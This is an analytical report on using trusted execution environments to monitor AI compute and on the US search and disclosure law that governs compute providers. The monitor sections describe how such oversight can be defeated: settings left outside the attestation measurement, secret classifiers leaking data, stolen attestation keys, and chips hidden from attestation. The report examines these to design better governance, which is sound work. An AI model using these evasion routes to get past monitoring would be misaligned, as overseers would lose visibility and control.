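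The GPU has its own built-in key and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. When a confidential virtual machine starts using it, the two agree on session keys. They encrypt everything they send each other before it passes through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the provider can see. A firewall on the GPU blocks the provider from the protected part of its memory and from most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value, and no public document explains what they are all for.

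The GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory. The memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, and Nvidia considers it impractical for an attacker to open the package and probe the connections.

The virtual machine also has to attest the GPU. It follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU to Nvidia's root certificate, checks with an Nvidia service whether any has been revoked, and compares the GPU's measurements with reference values from Nvidia. It allows programs to use the GPU only after these checks. The GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before it goes to another customer.

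Large models need several GPUs. On an H100 server, one customer can have all eight GPUs in a protected group, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, encrypt that traffic too. Ansari's April 2026 statement that confidential mode did not yet support several GPUs was therefore out of date. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs.

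### What the large clouds rent out

The large clouds' standard confidential computing products lag well behind what the chips support. Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series* offers one H100 with an AMD processor. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists a machine with one H100 and an Intel processor. According to Google Cloud's *release notes*, Google also made a machine with one RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell GPU, generally available in August 2026. Customers can't join Google's confidential GPU machines into clusters, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*.

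Confidential machines without a GPU are easier to get. Microsoft made a new generation with Intel TDX generally available in February 2026, and Google offers both Intel and AMD versions. They are fast enough for some AI work. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that running Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights confidentially on Intel processors reduced the amount of text processed per second by less than 10%.

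AWS has its own design. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes AWS's assurance that its staff can maintain machines with this design only through a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

### What the provider can still see

On an infrastructure service, confidential computing prevents the provider from reading prompts, outputs, code, training data and weights, even when it has a good reason to, such as a credible report of abuse. Whether a government may compel the provider to build a way to read them is a constitutional question.

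The provider also loses some usage metadata. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode switches off the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. It also limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. A provider that planned to recognise training from detailed readings would have to get them from the customer's software.

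Identity checks and compute accounting still work under confidential computing. The provider knows who pays, which chips the customer rents and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much data they send and where. It can also see some finer detail. Gu and colleagues found that the labels on encrypted GPU commands were readable and could sometimes reveal the type of command with high accuracy.

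Classifying workloads by their power draw should still be possible, but the classifier would need examples recorded in confidential mode. In one test on a B200 GPU, the same model drew 687 watts normally and 543 watts in confidential mode, because the GPU spent more time waiting.

On a managed model service, a TEE hides nothing from the provider by default, since the provider's own program handles the prompts. The provider has to design the service so that its staff can't read them, and let outsiders verify this. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) discusses four such designs already in use, by Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil. In each, the user's app checks an attestation and then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. The operator of such a service has no readable logs for human reviewers unless the protected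 program is written to release them.

### How much slower it is

Recent measurements of the slowdown from confidential mode range from almost nothing to more than a third. The most detailed are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which compares two runs of each job on the same server, one with confidential mode and one without. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, but they also published the unfavorable results. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests on an H100 rented from Google. Nvidia published its own figures in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026).

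| Test | Hardware | Model size (weights) | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion | Throughput 15% lower |
| The same | One H100 | 30 billion | Throughput 17% lower |
| Inference, Nvidia | B300 server | 397 billion | Throughput 1 to 7.5% lower |
| Inference, Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 8 billion | Throughput 34 to 39% lower |
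| The same, adapted software | One B200 | 72 billion | Usually about 1% lower, at worst 6.5% |
| The same, adapted software | Four B200s | 229 billion | Throughput 1.5% lower |
| The same, adapted software | Eight B200s | 229 billion | Throughput about 3% lower |
| Training, Asad and Grunseid, 16-bit | Eight B200s | 41 billion | Each step takes 13% longer |
| Training, 8-bit | Eight B200s | 41 billion | Each step takes 24% longer |

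Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the throughput in confidential mode, which is lower. The table uses normal throughput as the base, as in the other tests. Users of their service also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first word of an answer.

Most of the variation in the inference results comes from software. Every instruction that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay. The GPU also lost a lot of time waiting for each new token to be copied back to the processor, and moving the copying to a separate thread almost eliminated this wait. A reported slowdown is therefore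 of little use unless the software version is also given.

With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them also takes time, and better software can't remove this delay. The delay is greatest when the model reads a prompt, so it affects short answers most. On eight B200s, the performance loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048. *Confidential LLM Inference* and *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested an H100 and an H200 respectively, also found that the slowdown shrank as the GPU processed more work at once.

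A 3% loss of throughput means buying about 3.1% more hardware. For a service that spends $1 billion a year on inference, that is $31 million, or about three times the cost of a content classifier that adds 1% to that spending.

The performance of confidential computing has improved much more for training than for inference. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average in confidential mode. GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, took 41.6 times as long. Tuning reduced this to about three times as long. A 13% slowdown would turn a 90-day run into one of 102 days.

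But the 13% applies to a single server, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Servers normally exchange data directly between GPU memory and the network card. Confidential mode blocks that route, so the data have to pass through the processor's memory over a much slower encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect. Until hardware makers fix this, the largest training runs will probably stay outside TEEs, because it is hard for a customer to hide a frontier run in one or for a developer to use one to prove how it trained a frontier model.

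### A monitor inside the protected machine

Gloria Z wrote her post as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has proposed an international treaty on AI, but her views are not necessarily MIRI's. She argues that TEEs could enforce safety rules without anyone reading users' conversations. Every request would pass through access controls, a safety classifier and a log inside the TEE, and the hardware would prove that the approved program was running. An auditor would check the program instead of the conversations.

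Suppose a chemist sends a question to a model that runs on rented machines, and the monitor looks for help with chemical weapons. One way to handle the request would be:

1. The chemist's app asks the machine for an attestation. It checks the signatures and looks up the measurement in a public list of approved versions.
2. If the version is on the list, the app and the protected program agree on an encryption key, and the app sends the question. The provider's network carries it but can't read it.
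3. The program decrypts the question and checks a signed token from a separate identity service. The token shows that the account may use the model, and the identity service never sees the question.
4. The model writes its answer while the classifier scores the question and answer together. If the score gets too high, the program stops the answer.
5. The program encrypts the answer and sends it to the chemist. It then writes a log entry with the account number, the amount of computation and the verdict, and deletes the text.
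6. The provider receives only the log entry, signed with a key that never leaves the TEE.

If the classifier flags the exchange, Gloria Z would send it to a second private AI system for a decision. The provider might then learn that account 4711 had twice asked for help with a nerve agent, without seeing the messages. That protects the chemist's privacy, but it gives the provider very little evidence if the chemist disputes the decision. The published rules would have to state whether a person may ever see a flagged conversation, and under what conditions.

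Such a monitor could also help detect tasks that an attacker splits over many conversations. It could store a month of prompts, encrypted with a key that only the approved program can use, and search them for related requests. The provider would not hold a readable archive.

The same approach could work for training and testing. Ansari lists facts that a developer might prove to a regulator without revealing its model or data: that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, that it left out a prohibited dataset, or that its total computation stayed below a threshold. Ansari classifies this use of TEEs as still needing research. A purely mathematical proof would not require trusting the chip maker, but Gloria Z notes that using one to show which model produced an answer slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

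### Who has to agree on the program

The user, the model's owner and the compute provider all have to accept the program, as does any regulator that relies on the verdicts. If the measurement is wrong, the user's app can refuse to send the prompt, the model's owner can withhold the key to the weights, the provider can refuse to supply the machine, and the regulator can reject the log.

This arrangement suits a managed service, where one program serves every customer. It is much harder to apply to an infrastructure service, where each customer installs different software. The provider would have to make its monitor a condition of the rental and prevent the customer from switching it off. A customer with full control of its virtual machine could pass the attestation and then start another program, so the approved system would have to exclude remote login and tools for installing software. Customers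 who accepted these restrictions would largely lose the freedom they rent infrastructure for.

A matching hash proves that the machine loaded a particular program, but not that the program is harmless. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash. Ideally the developer publishes the code and pins the version of every tool and library, so that anyone can build an identical copy. Where that is impractical, a trusted outside service can build the program and sign the result.

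The measurement also has to include every setting that affects the program's behaviour. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's design in which the security firm Trail of Bits treated gaps in the measurement as a major source of weaknesses. For example, if a monitor reads its alarm threshold from a file outside the measurement, the operator can set the threshold so high that nothing triggers the alarm, and the attestation will still pass verification. In Tinfoil's design, the hardware measures the configuration file too.

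### Updating a classifier, or keeping it secret

If the classifier is part of the measured software, every update changes the measurement, and the parties have to approve the new one. The developer can publish each version's hash in a permanent public log, and users' apps can refuse any version that isn't in the log. This also makes it difficult to target one user with a special version.

Updates are faster if the measured program accepts any classifier signed with a particular key, because nobody has to approve each version. However, whoever holds the key can then change what the monitor detects. A reasonable compromise would be to let the developer issue urgent updates alone, but have them expire unless an auditor approves them within a few days.

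A developer that wants to keep its classifier secret can encrypt it before sending it into the TEE, as with the model's weights. The public would see only its hash, and auditors could test it under a confidentiality agreement. The open part of the program would limit what the secret part can send out. If it allows only eight possible verdicts, for instance, each request can reveal at most three bits. A malicious classifier could still leak 3,000 bits over 1,000 requests, enough for about 375 characters of text.

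Even a genuine verdict can reveal sensitive information. If the classifier secretly flags everyone who mentions a strike, one bit per request is enough to make a list of union organisers. Open code around a secret classifier can prove how much information leaves the TEE, but only someone who has examined the classifier can tell what that information is about.

### Computation outside the attested machine

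An attestation covers only one virtual machine, so an operator could run an approved monitor on most of its chips and something else on the rest. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator hid 1% of that capacity, the hidden chips could perform 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in 116 days.

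This is a minor problem for a provider monitoring its tenants, because it knows what chips it owns and who rents them, but a serious one for a regulator checking the provider or a developer with its own data centre. Gloria Z suggests comparing the declared work with the site's power use and network traffic, and repeating a random sample of the declared jobs. An inspector could also have a GPU run a quick calculation that it can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. She doesn't think anyone has a settled method for proving that the declarations are complete.

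Chip counters could help with monitoring, but they conflict with the privacy that TEEs are meant to provide. Researchers have shown that performance counters can leak secrets from AMD's confidential virtual machines, and Nvidia disables its own counters for this reason. A regulator that wanted exact counts from the chip would need a meter that reports only coarse totals.

Attestations also lose their value when someone finds a flaw in the hardware or firmware. Google Cloud announced on 11 August 2026 that it was dealing with a vulnerability in Intel's TDX firmware. After such a discovery, a verifier should reject reports from machines that still run the old version.

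### When the owner of the machine is the suspect

Chip makers designed TEEs mainly to stop software attacks, including those by the provider's own administrators. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as outside what Nvidia's confidential mode protects against. Physical attacks published in 2025 broke some of the guarantees TEEs had offered. In attacks of this general kind, someone with access to the server places a device on the connection between the processor and its memory, records the encrypted traffic and uses regularities in it to recover keys.

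A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen prompt, because whoever has it can sign a report about any software, including an approved monitor that isn't running. A remote verifier would receive a valid certificate and the expected measurement.

How much these attacks matter depends on who has physical access to the server. A cloud customer has none, so it can't use them to defeat a monitor the provider runs. But the customer has to rely on the provider's guards, cameras and staff to keep its data private. A TEE still helps, because an attacker needs equipment and a visit to the server, rather than just an administrator's password.

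A suspect that owns the machine has all the access and time it needs to tamper with it. This applies to a developer that trains in its own data centre, a company that installs its own chips in rented space, and a provider that colludes with a customer. A regulator shouldn't rely on attestation alone from any of them. It would also need inspections, and seals or enclosures that show whether someone has opened the server. Ansari argues, by analogy with nuclear inspections, that the right standard is to detect tampering rather than make it impossible.

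Every party also has to trust the companies that make the chips. Intel, AMD and Nvidia control the root certificates, and anyone able to misuse them could certify a fake device. All three companies are American, which would be a problem in a treaty between the United States and China. Gloria Z finds this dependence the hardest part to accept, and hopes that open chip designs will reduce it. Outside researchers can't inspect most of Nvidia's system. Gu and colleagues could study Nvidia's open-source driver, but had to speculate about parts of the GPU.

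### The surveillance objection

Even if all this works, someone could still oppose building it. Hardware that proves every prompt went through a weapons classifier could also prove that every prompt went through a classifier for political dissent, and switching between them would take only a software update. Critics fear that officials who want to spy on everyone would take over a system designed to protect privacy, and they think this is already happening with online age checks. They also distrust the technology because companies have long used similar hardware to restrict what people can do with devices and films they have bought.

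Gloria Z shares the fear and calls the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible failures. But she argues that the alternative may be worse, because people who believe that privacy and misuse prevention are incompatible may try to ban private AI services or demand access to everyone's chats. A TEE lets outsiders see the rules that apply to a conversation without seeing the conversation. Citizens could also use attestations to check whether a government is misusing AI for surveillance.

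The reply is convincing for users of the large model services that already retain prompts for possible staff review, because an attested monitor that releases only a verdict would give them more privacy than they have now. It is much less convincing for someone who runs an open model on a rented machine, since nobody reads those prompts today and a compulsory monitor would be a new intrusion.

Openness also does not protect anyone from a government that orders a change publicly. Users would see the new measurement in the log, but they could not switch to another provider to avoid the new version if the law required every provider to run it. The designers could slow such a change by writing the permitted categories into the open part of the program and requiring several independent parties to sign each release. A legislature could override both safeguards, so lasting limits on what such a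 monitor may look for have to be set in law.

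## United States law on searches and disclosure

American law already limits what a compute provider may look for and whom it may tell. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches by the government, dates from 1791, and Congress passed the two main statutes in 1968 and 1986, long before providers rented out AI chips. The limits depend largely on whether a provider monitors customers for its own reasons, chooses to give its findings to the government, or is compelled by the government to monitor or report. They also differ between usage metadata and content.

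| Who decides | Usage metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The provider monitors by choice | Allowed | Allowed with the customer's consent, or where the provider needs the check to run or protect the service |
| The provider gives findings to the government by choice | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Forbidden for most cloud services unless an exception applies |
| The government compels monitoring or disclosure | A subpoena or court order is enough for one customer's records. A general duty to report is probably constitutional, but Congress would have to authorise it | Investigators need a warrant for one customer's content. A general duty to search everyone's is constitutionally doubtful |

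The table covers federal law only, and assumes an American customer and a provider that sells to the public.

### Looking at customers' data

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 (the U.S. Code chapter *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*) makes it a crime to access a communication service's systems without authorisation and read the messages stored there, but it exempts conduct that the service provider authorises. A provider that searches its own servers therefore doesn't commit this offence, though it may well breach its contract.

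The Wiretap Act of 1968 makes it a crime to intercept the content of communications on their way from sender to recipient, with two relevant exceptions. Under the provider exception, a provider's employees may intercept content in the normal course of their work if this is a necessary part of delivering the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. Under the consent exception, anyone may intercept a communication if one party to it agrees, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Some states are stricter, such as California, which requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation.

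Content checks on a managed model service fit these exceptions fairly easily. The provider's software has to receive a prompt to answer it, so the provider can argue that it is a party to the exchange, and the customer has usually agreed to abuse checks in the contract. On a rented machine, the provider only carries traffic between its tenant and the tenant's users. The provider exception would cover inspecting that traffic if the tenant seemed to be attacking the provider's network. It is much harder to apply to a general search for dangerous AI work, which doesn't threaten the provider's own property.

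Neither the Wiretap Act nor the Pen Register Act prevents a provider from recording usage metadata. The Wiretap Act protects only the content of communications. The Pen Register Act restricts recording the addresses of communications, but lets providers do this to run and protect their networks.

### Telling the government

The Stored Communications Act is much stricter about providers disclosing customer data than about their looking at it. The businesses it covers include "remote computing services", which provide computer storage or processing to the public over a communications network. Renting out GPUs over the internet fits that definition well, and a managed model service probably does too, since it processes text that customers send. A landlord who supplies only space and power for a customer's own chips probably isn't providing computer processing. A company's internal use of its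 own data centres isn't a service to the public, so the Act wouldn't stop Google from reporting Google DeepMind's training runs.

A remote computing service may not knowingly give a government body "a record or other information pertaining to" a customer. A log showing that a customer used 5,000 H100s for a month is such a record, so a provider alarmed by it can't simply send it to the Commerce Department, even though the log contains none of the customer's data.

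Under narrow exceptions, the provider may disclose records with the customer's consent, in response to a warrant, court order or subpoena, or when necessary to deliver the service or protect the provider's rights or property. The U.S. Code (2010) also allows disclosure in emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury, and in reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes them on to the police. The Attorney General must tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received emergency disclosures from, according to FindLaw's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*.

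A provider can report a customer that pays with stolen cards in order to protect its own property, and can report a customer that seems to be preparing a nerve-agent attack because of the emergency. No exception clearly covers reporting a customer that has hidden its Chinese owners and trained a very large model, unless that customer consented in advance. A monitoring scheme based on voluntary reports would therefore need a consent clause in nearly every contract.

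The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to give customer records "to any person other than a governmental entity". Ordinary business depends on such transfers, for example to auditors and debt collectors, and private recipients have no power to arrest anyone. Under this statute, one provider could warn another about a suspicious account. A private clearinghouse that existed mainly to pass warnings to the government would be riskier, because a court might treat it as part of the government or as its agent. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children counted as a government body or its agent, although it is legally a private nonprofit.

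The restriction on records is a problem for regulators as well as for well-meaning providers. The Act has an exception for warrants, court orders and subpoenas but none for regulations, and an agency can't override a statute. The training reports in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have conflicted with the Act unless providers had made consent a condition of service. The same is true of any scheme in which providers automatically report high-risk customers. Congress could solve the problem by adding an exception. The November 2026 rule on remote access largely avoids it, because a customer that wants the chips can agree to be named in the operator's licence application.

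### When the Act protects content

The Act bars a remote computing service from disclosing the content of customers' communications to anyone, including private parties. The ban covers only content that the customer sent electronically or that results from processing what the customer sent. A model's answer to a prompt fits that description, and weights trained on uploaded data arguably do too.

The protection applies only if the provider holds the content solely to store or process it for the customer, and the customer has not authorised the provider to access it for any other service. Prompts probably qualify if the contract lets the provider read them only to answer them and keep the service secure, but they may not if it also lets the provider mine them for advertising. The text leaves open whether abuse monitoring is an "other service", so a carefully drafted contract would describe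 it as part of the processing. Content that loses this protection might still count as "other information pertaining to" the customer, which the provider could share with companies but not voluntarily give to the government.

The exceptions for protected content resemble those for records, but they also allow a provider to give a law enforcement agency content that the provider obtained "inadvertently" and that appears to concern a crime. An engineer who finds a ransom note while repairing a disk could use this exception. A provider that used a classifier to search for such notes could hardly call the discovery inadvertent, so deliberate monitoring rules out one of the most natural ways to report content to the police.

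Investigators use compulsory process to get data about a particular customer. A subpoena gets them basic details such as name, address, payment source and session times. For fuller logs, they need a court order, which requires specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. For content held by a remote computing service, the 1986 statute still allows a subpoena if the government notifies the customer. But providers have insisted on warrants since *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which an appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment protects stored email. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) describes stored content as already subject to a statutory warrant requirement, which is a fair account of practice but overstates what the statute requires.

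### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so a company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons doesn't violate it. Investigators may generally repeat a search that a private party has already made. Lu argues that a monitoring law could take this freedom away, because a company that searches mainly to help the government becomes its agent. She cites *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024), a Lawfare analysis by Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, for the warning that a duty to look inside customers' data could force providers to build a government backdoor.

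Lower courts use different tests to decide whether a company acted as a government agent when it conducted a search. Some ask whether the government knew about and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the government. Others ask whether the company was performing a public function, acting under compulsion or cooperating with officials. Companies have easily shown that they had their own reasons for searching. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), Facebook only had to say that it had "an independent business purpose" in looking for child sexual abuse material.

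Lu doubts that providers could claim business reasons for inspecting training runs if a new law required it. There is no public sign that they now examine the models customers train on rented machines, so checks that began only after a law required them would hardly look like a business decision. The big providers have a stronger case for their content checks on managed services, which they introduced without a legal duty to do so. Lu also thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 draft would have passed this test, since it required providers to report training runs they knew about but not to actively search for them.

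*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) supports her argument and arguably extends it. Federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and permitted tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because officials had removed the legal obstacles to them and made clear that they wanted the results. If a law only encouraged providers to scan content, courts could likewise treat the scans as government searches.

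However, the Court upheld the warrantless tests because their purpose was railway safety rather than prosecution, and train crews already worked under close regulation. A court could therefore find the monitoring reasonable even if it decided that a provider was the government's agent. The argument would be stronger for a narrow check on a few very large customers than for a scan of everyone's prompts.

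Even when a provider monitors voluntarily and one of the exceptions allows it to send the police a conversation its classifier flagged, an officer who reads the conversation may be going further than the private search did. Appeals courts disagree about this when software flagged an image and no employee looked at it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and *Ackerman*, the courts found that investigators had gone beyond the private search when they opened files the company had not viewed. Two other appeals courts allowed investigators to open such files, one of them because it trusted the matching software.

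That software compares a file's hash with the hashes of known illegal images, so a match is almost certainly correct. A classifier that judges whether a chat is about nerve agents is far less reliable, and a court would have less reason to treat its flag as equivalent to reading the chat. A provider that wants its reports to hold up in court should have an employee read the chat first. This conflicts with the privacy case for fully automated review, which is the safest design for users but gives police the weakest right to look at the chat.

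### Cloud content after *Chatrie*

A government search normally requires a warrant if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the "third-party doctrine", people lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The doctrine comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976), which concerned a customer's bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which concerned the phone numbers a subscriber dialled. On a strict reading, the doctrine would leave almost everything in the cloud unprotected.

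*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) was the first major retreat from the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained a week of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The Supreme Court held that they needed a warrant, because the records revealed so much about his life and he could hardly avoid creating them.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia used a warrant to make Google produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the bank. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours and Chatrie had turned on the tracking feature himself. It did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

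The majority compared location histories to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers. That reasoning fits training data, code and model weights on a rented machine well. WilmerHale predicts that courts will extend protection to other cloud material that users treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities.

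Prompts are a less certain case because they resemble search queries. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, warned that the majority's reasoning could reach search histories, which suggests that *Kurtz* might be decided differently today. A long conversation with a chatbot about a divorce or an illness also looks more like private correspondence than a dialled phone number.

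Lu wrote before *Chatrie*, so she relied more on encryption. She argues that a customer who encrypts data, or pays for confidential computing, has done the equivalent of locking a briefcase, and a few trial courts have accepted similar comparisons. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a right to privacy because it resembles writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected from anyone able to translate it. *Chatrie* makes this dispute less important, because location histories were protected there based on the kind of data they were and whom they belonged to, even though the user hadn't locked anything.

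Companies and foreign customers may get less protection from *Chatrie* than its language suggests. Companies have weaker privacy rights than people, and nearly all customers that rent thousands of chips are companies. The majority in *Chatrie* wrote about visits to psychiatrists and political rallies, not about trade secrets. Foreign customers may have no claim at all. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to apply the Fourth Amendment to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A Chinese company that rents machines in Malaysia would probably fare no better, though one that rents them in Virginia would have a somewhat better argument. Many of the customers that American rules target are therefore among the least protected, but a scan of all content would also reach customers who are protected.

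*Chatrie* also bears on monitors that run inside protected hardware and release only a verdict. Supporters of such monitors could cite *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), in which the Court allowed a drug dog to sniff a car during a traffic stop because the sniff could reveal only contraband. But the justices in *Chatrie* wrote that Fourth Amendment protection doesn't depend on how much officials learn or what kind of information it is. A monitor could also flag lawful activity, since asking about nerve agents is usually legal and a classifier sometimes flags harmless chemistry. If the law required every provider to run such a monitor, the dog-sniff comparison would probably fail, although a court might still count the limited output in favour of finding the search reasonable.

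### How far metadata is exposed

Lu concludes that the third-party doctrine still leaves records of purchased compute and resource use unprotected. Several appeals courts have held the same for internet addresses, and *Chatrie* did not overrule *Smith* or *Miller*. Chip-hours are also easy to classify as unprotected under *Carpenter*, because they reveal little about anyone's private life.

Part of her reasoning is weaker than her conclusion. She stresses that providers collect these figures for routine business purposes, but the phone companies in *Carpenter* had collected their cell-tower records for the same reason. How much the records reveal and how freely the customer shared them seem to matter more. On that test, a monthly total of chip-hours is safe to demand, but a log of when each employee of a law firm sent a prompt, and to which model, is more personal.

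Readings used to classify workloads fall in between. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to measure the heat leaving a house to learn what was happening inside. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), an appeals court applied the same idea to a city's electricity meters, which recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. The court called the readings a search but allowed them, mainly because the city collected them to run a utility and not to investigate crimes. Power readings from a rented GPU can also be used to infer hidden activity from outside. The comparison is imperfect because homes get exceptional protection and the provider owns the GPU, but it suggests that courts would consider the purpose of compulsory readings and any limits on giving them to prosecutors.

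Like the *Chatrie* warrant, a demand for a list of every account that used 10,000 chips last month works backwards from a pattern to unknown people. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in a separate opinion that the police had chosen which phones to examine more closely without going back to a judge. A scheme that moves from totals to power readings to logs would be open to the same objection if officials alone decided when to take the next step.

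Providers have Fourth Amendment rights in their own business records as well. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before complying. The Court has allowed warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses such as gun dealers, but in *Patel* it refused to classify hotels as closely regulated, and cloud computing would be at least as hard to classify that way. A compute law should therefore let providers challenge a demand in court before they hand anything over.

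### Forced reports and forced code

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being censored. Lu distinguishes between requiring a provider to report facts and requiring it to write software. For reports, she applies the test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), under which the government may require commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. A report that a customer used a certain number of chips for 90 days would pass easily.

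A requirement to report whether a model could assist malicious hacking is harder to defend. The provider would have to predict the model's abilities and decide what counts as malicious, and Lu thinks a court might then apply a stricter test. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which supports her view, an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the law required them to give opinions on disputed matters. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking the provider for measurements and making its own judgment of the danger.

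Lu's argument about software concerns providers that can't read their customers' data and would have to build a way in. She starts with the 2016 dispute in which the FBI wanted Apple to write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so no court finally settled the matter. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and other decisions treat at least some encryption code as protected speech. Lu argues that a compulsory backdoor would also make Amazon, Microsoft and Google contradict their public promises about privacy. A court that accepted her argument would allow the requirement only if the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. She expects a backdoor into all accounts to fail that test, because few customers are dangerous and those who are can encrypt their data themselves.

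This is the weakest part of her case. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool that nobody outside the company reads looks like the second kind. Since 1994, a federal law has required telephone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps, and the courts have not treated this as compelled speech. That law doesn't require a company to decrypt messages for which it lacks the key, but Congress chose that limit. Congress could also avoid the compelled-speech question by restricting which services providers may sell. For example, a ban on renting confidential GPUs to unverified customers would regulate sales without requiring anyone to write code.

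Without such a law, a provider is free to design a system that it can't open. Google did something similar in July 2025, when it moved location histories from its servers to users' own devices. According to the Supreme Court, Google says it can no longer answer the kind of warrant that led to Chatrie. Lu prefers hardware that reports only the facts a regulator needs, such as total computation, so that no backdoor is necessary. She concedes that giving regulators less information makes the scheme less useful to them.

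### Child-abuse reports and bank reports

Federal law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they learn of it, but doesn't require them to look for it. Large platforms scan for it anyway, for their own reasons. An appeals court relied on the distinction between reporting and searching in *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the bank case of the same name. Google had to report the images it found, but no law required it to compare customers' files with known images, so the court concluded that Google wasn't acting for the government.

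A similar law for AI could require providers to report misuse they discover, such as an attempt to design a pathogen, and could add an exception to the Stored Communications Act for such reports. This would leave current content checks on managed services constitutionally safe, but a provider could avoid the duty by not looking. Platforms have strong commercial reasons to find abuse images, which would ruin their reputations. A small GPU cloud has less reason to find out what its most valuable customer is training. Abuse images are also illegal in themselves, and known ones are easy to recognise, whereas a training run or a question about viruses may be lawful.

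Bank law goes further. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later amendments require the monitoring itself. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Act's original requirements to keep records and report large domestic cash transactions. Two years later, the first *Miller* case established that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records. The government can therefore compel banks to monitor customers without making each review an illegal search.

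The bank model fits usage metadata fairly well, because providers already hold the figures, as banks do, and the third-party doctrine probably still covers both kinds of record. It fits content badly, because the data on a rented machine are closer to the contents of a safe-deposit box than to payments. A bank watches the payments it makes for a customer, but it doesn't open safe-deposit boxes to look for evidence of crime. After *Chatrie*, a law requiring providers to search that data would face the strongest constitutional objections.

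Congress would also have to copy some less visible parts of bank law. A bank that reports a customer is immune from the customer's lawsuit, and it may not reveal that it made the report. Without immunity, a provider that reported the wrong company could face a claim for damages under the Stored Communications Act. But immunity also encourages unnecessary reports. A bank risks a penalty for missing a report and almost nothing for filing an unnecessary one, so it has good reason to report anything doubtful, and a compute provider under the same rules would too.

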